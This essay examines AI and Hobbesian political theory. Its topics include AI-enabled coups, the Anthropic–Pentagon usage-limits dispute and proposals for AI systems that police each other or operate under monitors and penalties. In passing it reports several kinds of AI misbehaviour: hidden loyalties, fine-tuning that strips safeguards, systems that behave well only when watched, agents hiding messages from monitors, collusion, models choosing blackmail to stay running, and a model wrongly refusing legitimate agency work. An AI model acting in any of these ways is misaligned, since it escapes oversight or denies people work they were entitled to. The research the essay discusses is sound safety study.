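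The closest historical comparison that Kulveit and colleagues draw is to the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a good deal of their oil money on their citizens. Saudis and Omanis do lack a way to remove their rulers, which is closer to the complaint that Kulveit and colleagues make.

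Even the political effect of oil is uncertain. Michael Ross found that since the 1970s oil has helped autocrats stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has before it finds oil probably matter a great deal. But every oil state has needed people to serve in its army and police, so a government with automated forces would depend less on its people than any oil state has.

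The paper on token taxes proposes a tax on the use of AI, and says governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, since voters have more power now than they would then. But a later government that no longer needed voters could keep the tax and stop spending the proceeds on them. The tax would also make the state partly dependent on AI revenue, which is the danger described in the rentier comparison.

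A small group could exploit the same change deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation, which has always restrained those who want to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A few people inside a company or government might have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

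Suppose that 2% of an army of 10,000 would obey any order at all. Those 200 soldiers could hardly hold a capital city by themselves. But if each could direct 50 armed machines, together they would control 10,000, and the ruler could do without the other 9,800 soldiers.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers and governments to forbid systems that serve one person's ambitions, to have independent experts test for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the most capable systems among several bodies. A president planning a coup would not enforce these rules on himself. They could still work if legislators, courts, rival agencies and the developers' own staff all had the right to inspect the systems, because he would have to get past all of them. Even he would have a selfish reason to accept the tests for hidden loyalties, since his systems might secretly obey someone else.

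Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, presents an economic version of the argument as a worst case. Following Acemoglu and Robinson, he argues that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. If robots did the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing. They would then have no material reason to pay for public schools, hospitals, or the universal basic income that many people expect to replace wages.

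Carvalho illustrates the problem with a family that owns a car factory. At present the family sells cars, pays workers and buys what it needs, and the government collects tax at each step. With good enough robots, the family could use the factory to make more robots, which would grow its food and clean its house. The government would then have no wages or sales to tax. Carvalho notes that even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and had obligations to them.

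A government could still tax the family's land and robots directly, but having the political strength to demand the money would be harder than collecting it. Carvalho's elite would also have to stay united. Families with robot armies would have good reason to fear one another, and Hobbes would expect them to fight or to submit to one family among them. One family might seek public support against the rest, but only if the public still had something to offer.

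Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions to stop a few companies from controlling most of the economy. But he expects the American government to finance the leading AI companies, protect their secrets and merge them into its security agencies. A competition authority would then have to act against its own government's partners. Cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken those companies, but Carvalho thinks owners would still stop needing workers.

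These arguments would also undermine Hobbes's premise that people are roughly equal in strength. He thought this equality made people dangerous to one another, and it has also made them dangerous to their rulers. But hardly anyone could threaten a ruler whose guards, cooks and officials were all machines that obeyed him.

### How much governments still need people

In 2026 no government is close to doing without its people. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, and corporate income tax provided about 9%. Some individual income tax falls on investments, and that share would rise if AI profits went to shareholders instead of workers. For now, though, mass unemployment would ruin the government's finances.

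Government offices mostly use AI to help their staff. Bullock and colleagues found that most of the more than 1,000 uses in a 2023 inventory of American federal agencies involved sorting data or supporting human decisions. Use has grown quickly since then, and AI agents can now complete long pieces of software work with little supervision, which they could not do when Bullock and colleagues were writing. The Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at selected agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In December 2025 the defence department opened a platform of AI tools to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, but giving them these tools does not remove any of them from the chain of command.

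AI has gone furthest towards replacing people in surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after live facial recognition cameras picked people out of crowds. Without the cameras, this would have taken a great many people to watch the crowds, but officers still had to make the arrests. The American immigration agency gave its officers a phone app that identifies people by their faces, yet it also announced in January 2026 that it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. A government that wanted to coerce more people therefore still had to hire more officers.

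Surveillance can weaken the public even if it replaces no police officers. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases helped to suppress later unrest. People have to find one another before they can refuse together, and cameras that recognise them make this riskier.

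The war in Ukraine is the best test of whether machines can replace soldiers. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots, steered remotely by its soldiers, to capture Russian troops. Yet in January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were wanted for avoiding the draft. Even an army that relies heavily on drones can run short of people, and it still matters when they refuse to serve. But suppressing unarmed civilians might take fewer people than fighting Russia, so a ruler could stop needing his subjects' cooperation at home before he could fight a war without soldiers.

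### Slow offices, courts and citizens with their own AI

Governments may take a long time to use what AI can do. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose new system correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up. Slow adoption would give legislatures time to make rules, but it does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual change. Some parts of government may also adopt AI sooner than others. A ruler who fears a revolt is likely to equip his security service well before his tax office or the courts that could restrain that service.

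Courts can sometimes correct unlawful automated decisions, if belatedly. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated method that averaged welfare recipients' yearly incomes to identify supposed overpayments, then demanded the money back. Government lawyers had doubted its legality as early as 2014. In November 2019 a federal court declared one such debt unlawful, and the government eventually dropped claims worth about 1.7 billion Australian dollars against more than 400,000 people. The court did not need force, because ministers expected to obey it and to face voters. But the victims waited years, and courts can do even less for people who do not know that software has made a decision about them.

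AI could also help citizens to be heard. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents could attend local government meetings and represent the preferences of people who have no time to go. The same kind of agent could read a new regulation, compare it with the constitution and tell millions of people on the same day if the government had broken its own rules. In Weingast's model, citizens need this kind of shared knowledge before they can act against a ruler. But they must also be able to withhold something the ruler needs, and AI could remove that leverage even while it keeps them well informed.

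A government could license citizens' AI agents or make the companies that run them cut people off. It would have more trouble controlling models that people run on their own computers, so these would give the public the most independence. But they would give the same independence to groups like Aum Shinrikyo. Hammond warns that if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences, the result could be the AI Leviathan that supporters of open models fear.

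### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If soldiers protect the public by refusing some orders, designers could try to make the AI systems that replace them refuse too. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for, much as an accountant may not falsify the books on his employer's orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the idea. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar case and suggests that such systems would be harder to use for hacking or subverting democratic institutions.

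Machines might even be better than soldiers at refusing orders, because soldiers have to guess whether their comrades will refuse too. Ten thousand machines running the same model would probably all refuse the same order, and none would have a family or a pension to risk. Legislators could also test the machines in advance with thousands of hypothetical orders, which no army could do with its soldiers.

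But whoever could retrain that model would change ten thousand decisions at once. A ruler who wants human soldiers to fire on a crowd has to win over many of them, and some will warn others. He may need only a few engineers to alter a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, could remove many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model of the time. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but a government that owns a model can train it as it likes.

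Obedience to law also protects people only as far as the law does. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would have AI systems refuse to fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or evade the courts, but treats unjust statutes as a separate problem, though for someone living under a tyrant they are the main one. A ruler who controls the legislature can make an order lawful before he gives it, and machines that follow the law would then carry it out, even where a human guard might have refused.

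When people disagree about the law, somebody has to decide whose reading the machines will follow. The designers of a law-following machine militia in Leicestershire in 1642 would have had to choose in advance between the King's orders and Parliament's. If they had told it to obey the courts, whoever appointed the judges would have gained control of it.

The government is the buyer most likely to want a model that never refuses. A legislature could withhold money for such models, and courts could order inspections, but both would need engineers who could tell whether the model in use was the one they had approved, and the power to switch it off if it was not. A private developer can also refuse to supply an unrestricted model. In early 2026, Anthropic and the American defence department were in dispute over the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the public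 relies on a developer's refusal for protection, it depends on a company it did not elect.

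## Whether a state must command the AI that private companies build

Since March 2025, the American company Anthropic has supplied a version of its Claude models, called Claude Gov, to the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides whom to kill. At first, the department did not treat either limit as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

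That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department's contractors. Or he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence,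 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the department instead. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

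The two courts disagreed, partly because the statutes differ. In California, Judge Rita Lin applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that the government had illegally punished it for criticising official policy. In Washington on 25 September, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company could therefore be a risk even if its motives were good.

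The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the military, but it does not bar other federal agencies from buying Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

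### The argument from the monopoly of force

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that the dispute was about who holds ultimate power. He quoted at length from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. They share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI is becoming a means of force comparable to nuclear weapons.
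2. A state cannot let anyone else hold a means of force that could rival its own.
3. A company that keeps the final say over how people use such AI holds it independently of the state.
4. The state must therefore have the final say over the companies that build it.

Thompson accepts that current models cannot rival the American military. If they are going to, as Amodei himself predicts, Thompson sees two options. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Thompson also makes the democratic argument that voters elected the President and not Amodei, which would apply even to a much weaker weapon.

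Smith argues from what a state needs to exist. If a private army can defeat a state, he says, that state can no longer make laws or protect anyone, whether it is China or the United States. He fears that a few executives with superintelligent AI would rule the world as warlords. He also asks why governments let the general public use AI agents without a licence, since an angry teenager might get one to order a lethal virus from a laboratory. Thompson's argument in the passages Smith quotes is about the company's power, so it would not justify licensing the company's customers. Smith is closer to Hobbes, who thought that whoever commands the militia is sovereign.

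Both writers move quickly from what governments will do to what people should accept. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more public oversight of AI, objects that a government can predictably crush a rival and still be wrong to do so. The prediction gives Anthropic a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't give citizens a reason to side with the government. Hobbes at least argued that citizens should side with the sovereign because it would protect them.

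### Whether a refusal to sell is a use of force

The first premise may well become true. Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, already gives it some support, and Emil Michael, the department's head of research, has called the model a national security matter in its own right. But as Wiblin points out, a government that thought companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably act against the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws, rather than single out one company over its contract. If Smith is right about the danger, an "any lawful use" clause hardly reduces it. Anthropic would have had the same models, engineers and computers after deleting two clauses, and OpenAI still has its models after accepting looser terms.

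The second premise is too strong. Weber's state can keep its monopoly of force while other people own guns, as long as it decides what they may do with them. Anthropic claimed no right to use force against anyone. An English gunsmith who refused to sell muskets to either side in 1642 would not have been raising an army of his own. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the department had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, and might have done so himself in Hegseth's position, but had no right to try to ruin a company for refusing to sell on the department's terms. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, agreed in a passage that Smith quotes. He thought the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier, and that the proper response was to cancel the contract and say why. Neither man remained a neutral observer, since both signed a brief supporting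 Anthropic in the appeals court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A company's refusal to supply the state matters much more if no other company can replace it. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. The best models perform about equally well, and users prefer the top one to its nearest competitors only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which a buyer can run on its own computers without the developer's help. As of September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That would be about seven months after the break, which is slow for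 an army at war but shows that Anthropic could not veto what the military did.

Because the government can easily find another supplier, one company's refusal also protects the public very little. Patel estimates that software could examine a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price falls tenfold each year, as he expects, the cost would be $300 million two years later. By then an openly available model could do the work, and the government would not need any company's permission. Patel still values the refusal because it might help establish a norm against mass surveillance.

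### The Pentagon's case

The department said it wanted neither of the things Anthropic prohibited. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. The department objected to letting a supplier decide. Wiblin reports an argument for this position from Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier has a say in those judgments, it has a say in military policy. Hobbes had warned that whoever interprets a law can become the legislator, and whoever interprets a contract could likewise come to set its terms.

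Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer with a missile approaching cannot wait for a company to answer. Anthropic probably offered exceptions to make the limits more flexible, but the offer would also have made the company part of an urgent military decision.

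The most serious fear was that a supplier could switch off a weapon during a war. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it could not alter a delivered model, shut it down or see what soldiers typed into it. Wiblin notes that the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly either. The government eventually dropped the claim about tampering with a delivered model, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the case, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

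The appeals court relied on a narrower worry, that Anthropic could train its next model to refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. Claude had already refused some requests from a public health agency in 2025, though that agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem. Testing can catch many such refusals, but not all. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A soldier might then discover it in battle, so the department has to be able to trust whoever trained the model.

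This is a good reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it applies to all of them. Judge Lin noted the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. An unrestricted contract does not show the buyer what a developer has trained into a model. Officials also behaved as if they trusted Anthropic more than they said. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. The department could answer that it had no replacement ready, and that this dependence was what worried it.

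Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the most defensible version of the department's position. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier of something essential to the military should not keep control over lawful uses of it. That argument would justify ending the contract and keeping Claude out of weapons systems. Hegseth's original order went much further, since it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

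### Who answers to whom

Thompson wants Congress and the President to decide how the military uses AI, but here the decision came from a secretary's memorandum and a President's post on social media. In American law, an order from the executive is not equivalent to an act of Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him that power. Hegseth had a stronger legal basis, since Congress had passed the two statutes he cited, and the appeals court found that he had stayed within one of them. But neither statute settles whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human approval. Sanders and Schneier conclude that people who object to these uses should get Congress to restrict them, so that the limits no longer depend on a company's conscience.

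Patel denies that anyone has a duty to help spy on citizens just because an elected government wants to. Much of the surveillance he fears would be lawful, because American officials often do not need a warrant to obtain data that people have shared with banks and phone companies. A promise to use AI only lawfully would therefore still allow that surveillance, and would be worth even less from an official planning an AI-enabled coup.

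Amodei's position has a similar weakness. He could decide next year to permit mass surveillance without a public debate, and no voter could remove him. Sanders and Schneier call his stand mostly posturing, and point out that Anthropic had willingly become a military supplier and a partner of the surveillance company Palantir. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Its new shareholders can punish its managers for losing money, but have no particular reason to punish them for dropping a limit that loses the company government contracts.

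Wiblin replies that the public was on Anthropic's side. In a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restricting military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it likes. That weakens the claim that the limits were undemocratic, but the public cannot enforce the limits through a poll. A free country needs people who can refuse the government, as Amodei could and most citizens cannot, but he was not answerable to the public for how he used that ability.

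### The East India Company's army

Britain tolerated a private army for much longer than we would expect from Smith's argument. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later monarchs allowed it to raise troops and make war. In 1765, after the company's victories in Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

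Parliament gained control of the East India Company in stages, beginning when the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the Company's directors show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenue and military affairs. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, which could overrule the directors on war and government. The Company kept its army until 1858, when Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown after much of the Bengal army rebelled.

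Politicians at the time also worried about what a government might do with the Company's power. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed putting the Company under seven commissioners, all his political allies. His opponents feared that he would use Indian jobs and money to control Parliament, and the House of Lords rejected the bill after George III pressured its members. The Act of 1784 gave ministers authority over policy but left most appointments to the Company.

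The British state survived alongside this army for a century, which counts against the claim that no state can tolerate a rival. But the Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and its soldiers were months away by sea, whereas an AI company's systems could operate in the capital. The people of Bengal gained much less from Parliament's control than the British did. They suffered a terrible famine in 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes, and they could not vote for its directors or for the politicians who later supervised them.

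### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress took control of nuclear technology much faster. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act transferred the bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the material for bombs and nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies ran many of these plants as contractors, but they could not own them or patent methods of making weapons. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence.

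The Act is the nearest precedent for what Smith wants. Unlike Hegseth's approach, it applied to everyone and specified who would be in charge and who would supervise them. It did much less to restrain the use of the bomb. The President could direct the commission to give weapons to the armed forces, and secrecy kept most citizens from knowing enough to object.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to nationalise than AI would be. The government had paid for the bomb and owned it, so Congress did not have to take it from a company with millions of customers. A bomb also needs rare material made in enormous plants, whereas a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks. Training the most capable models still requires large, visible data centres, so Congress could license that stage even if it could not control every copy afterwards.

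### What binds AI companies now

No American law gives a public body that kind of authority over AI companies. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would name somebody to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company can carry on even if an auditor finds that it has broken its promises.

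State laws have more force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about one two-millionth of Anthropic's value when it sold its shares. The RAISE Act in New York, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

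These state officials answer to voters, and a company cannot dismiss them as it could dismiss an auditor it had hired. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government may try to remove the only enforceable rules of this kind. The state laws also regulate developers rather than their customers, and neither law would stop the Department of War from using a model for mass surveillance.

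## Whether AI systems could be subjects or sovereign

The state laws in California and New York govern the companies that build AI, but writers have also applied Hobbes's argument to the AI systems themselves. Some want AI systems to band together against any that become dangerous. Others want AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to be put under outside rules backed by penalties. An AI system might also govern people, and a machine meets Hobbes's conditions for a ruler more easily than his conditions for a subject.

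### AI systems that restrain one another

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to produce dangerous AI systems even if nobody sets out to build them. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, copy the designs that do well and drop the rest, which is enough for a kind of natural selection. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Dishonest systems could spread quickly this way, because developers can produce new versions much faster than people have children.

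But selection does not always favour animals or machines that harm people. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that behaved well, and customers might choose AI systems the same way. Hendrycks answers that this favours systems that behave well only while somebody is watching, like the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly in emissions tests but polluted on the road. His prediction therefore depends on how well buyers and regulators can detect bad behaviour.

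Hendrycks thinks the best defence against an AI system that has already turned selfish may be an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that combine, with human help, to stop any one system from dominating. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. The strongest male in a troop of capuchin monkeys eats first and chooses his mates, but humans have weapons and can unite against a bully. Hendrycks wants engineers to build the means for AI systems with different aims to cooperate openly before anyone needs them. He points out that the internet's designers left out security and that decades of patches have not fully fixed this.

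Despite its name, the AI Leviathan differs considerably from Hobbes's theory. Boehm's bands keep their freedom by acting together against anyone who tries to rule them, whereas Hobbes's subjects give up the right to do that. The proposal is closer to Weingast's farmers and merchants, who can restrain a ruler only if each group expects the other to join in. Hendrycks acknowledges that it fails if one system is stronger than all the rest combined. If the strongest system has 30 units of computing power and seventy others have one each, 31 of the others must act together to outweigh it. If it has 71 units, all seventy together cannot stop it. Hendrycks also notes that wealth and power among humans are often distributed very unequally.

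Hendrycks also warns that AI systems able to combine against a rogue system could combine against people, which would be catastrophic. So he would keep them dependent on humans, perhaps by designing them to work properly only while people are doing well. He admits that people would have little to offer advanced AI, and that systems might evolve to escape any dependence that made them less efficient. He also accepts that his plan replaces the danger from a single system with the danger that the whole arrangement fails, but he thinks a group of systems with differing goals is plausibly the smaller risk.

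His own evolutionary argument creates a further problem, because a system that uses computing power to police others has less left for its own work and should lose ground to systems that leave the policing to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which players could pay to penalise those who contributed too little to a common fund. Some ordinary models sustained high cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less. A person or institution may have to pay or compel AI systems to restrain one another, and would then be closer to Hobbes's sovereign than the group is.

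### Penalties in place of trust

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing what AI agents do, whatever their motives, rather than relying on their goodwill or training. Their reasons are that training can leave a model with aims its developer did not intend, that a capable model may follow its rules only while they suit those aims, and that agents that are harmless on their own may cause harm together.

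A public document lists the system's prohibitions and the penalty for each violation. One program monitors the agents' recorded actions. Another warns, fines or suspends offenders, and restores them to active status if they behave. It can impose only the penalties in the document, and it records each one in a log that nobody can alter. This enforcer is subject to law, unlike Hobbes's sovereign. The people who can rewrite the document are much more like the sovereign.

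The central calculation, like the one that kept the two farmers from attacking each other, sets the penalty higher than anything an agent can gain by breaking a rule. But it leaves out the chance that the monitor misses the offender, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves describe agents that can hide messages in ordinary text. If the monitor caught one such violation in a hundred, the penalty would have to be over a hundred times the gain.

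The calculation also covers only agents that break the rules alone. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating alone, but two agents gain 30 each by cheating together. A penalty of 15 would deter an agent acting alone but not the pair, even though collusion is one of the dangers the system is meant to prevent.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that rules are easier to check than agents. With 1,000 agents, an inspector would have to examine 499,500 pairs to cover them all. He could instead check one set of rules once and then monitor each agent. This is less work, but a thousand agents can form larger conspiracies than ten can, so the inspector may have to raise the penalties as the population grows.

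Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same short title, tested the idea on a simulated market. Two language models each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. In every round each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. Such firms can collude without communicating if each makes only one product and leaves the other to its rival. For example, with the demand figures from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues and a cost of 40 per unit, customers pay 60 if the firms compete in both products and 70 if each firm makes only one, which raises each firm's profit from 1,600 to 1,800 a round.

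The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another, and ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first condition, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program checked the published quantities for signs of collusion, issued warnings, fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules and in 5.6% of the runs with penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference, which fits Hobbes's claim that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

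The effect of the penalties is large, but it may partly reflect how Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion. Their program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and they scored collusion by the same two signs. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs and still kept prices high. The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale where 2 means moderate collusion, so substantial collusion may have remained. The penalised firms also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it. No condition gave firms these notices without fines, so the notices may explain part of the drop. Agents outside a laboratory might also hack the monitor or move to a market without one, which these firms could not do.

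### Simulated commonwealths

Other researchers have tried to reproduce Hobbes's whole story with artificial agents. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring. Such programs often fail to cooperate when cheating brings a quicker reward. Long let them account for their opponents' learning, and let a majority vote establish a sovereign who altered their rewards. With these additions, the programs learned to cooperate. They were not trained on political philosophy, so they could not have been imitating Hobbes, but it is hard to separate the sovereign's effect from that of the other changes.

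In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used nine agents that ran on the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each began with some land and two days' food, and could farm, trade, rob or donate once a day. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate, in return for protection from everyone else. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. Hobbes would call this sovereignty by conquest, since the agents submitted one by one to whoever was robbing them.

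Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39% of actions before the agents came under one ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and offers to trade from 13% to 23%, while no agent ever donated anything. The agents accepted about three in ten offers under a ruler, roughly the same proportion as before, so having a ruler gave them more time to trade but didn't make them noticeably more willing to agree.

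Dai and colleagues' instructions to their agents explain a good deal of this. They told the agents to be self-centred, distrust strangers, value glory and rob if they ran short of food. They also told subordinates that they had no right to resist their superior. Resisted robberies fell from 31% of actions to 1%, but agents under a single ruler were no longer allowed to resist him, so a subject whose ruler took his whole harvest would have counted as living in peace.

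One result fits poorly with Hobbes's view that reason leads people towards peace. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable answers, which they regarded as the more rational ones, the agents only robbed and fought back. Memory did more to bring the agents under one ruler. Those that remembered only the previous day took much longer to submit, if they did so at all, apparently because they forgot how often they had lost.

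Language models have also almost certainly learned from *Leviathan* and many summaries of it. Agents that move from robbery to obedience may therefore be repeating a story they learned from those texts. Researchers could partly test this by removing words such as "commonwealth" from the instructions, or by giving the same game to human players. Until they do, *Artificial Leviathan* is very weak evidence about how governments first arose. The market experiment is stronger evidence about how AI systems might behave in markets, because it tested language models setting prices and output, which companies may well let them do.

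### Equality, fear and promises

Hobbes's argument for a sovereign assumes that people are equal enough for any one of them to kill any other. AI systems can be far more unequal than people, since one may run on a phone and another in a data centre. A small system might still disable a large one by exploiting a flaw in its software, much as Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting. Copies of one model are exactly equal, but they may all want the same result, in which case they would have nothing to fight over.

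Fear of death is harder to find in a machine. Pierucci and colleagues cite tests in which models chose blackmail when it seemed useful for reaching a goal or staying in operation. A model may do this because it can't pursue its goal after being switched off. If so, it might accept deletion as long as another copy would achieve the goal. To deter it, a sovereign would have to know what the goal was and threaten that.

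Hobbes's theory also requires subjects who can make promises. He thought nobody could covenant with an animal, because an animal does not understand speech and cannot accept a transfer of rights. Language models can discuss the terms of an agreement well, so they seem to pass that test. But whoever makes a covenant must also still exist when it is time to perform it. If a developer retrains a model the day after it makes a promise, it is unclear whether the party that made the promise still exists.

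The best comparison may be the prisoner in chains from chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, who owes his captor nothing because the captor has not trusted him with his liberty. An AI system that its developer constantly watches and can switch off would owe nothing for the same reason. Agents under the penalties that Pierucci and colleagues propose are therefore not subjects in Hobbes's sense, and an agent that escapes has broken no covenant. This is no objection to the penalties, which never rely on a promise.

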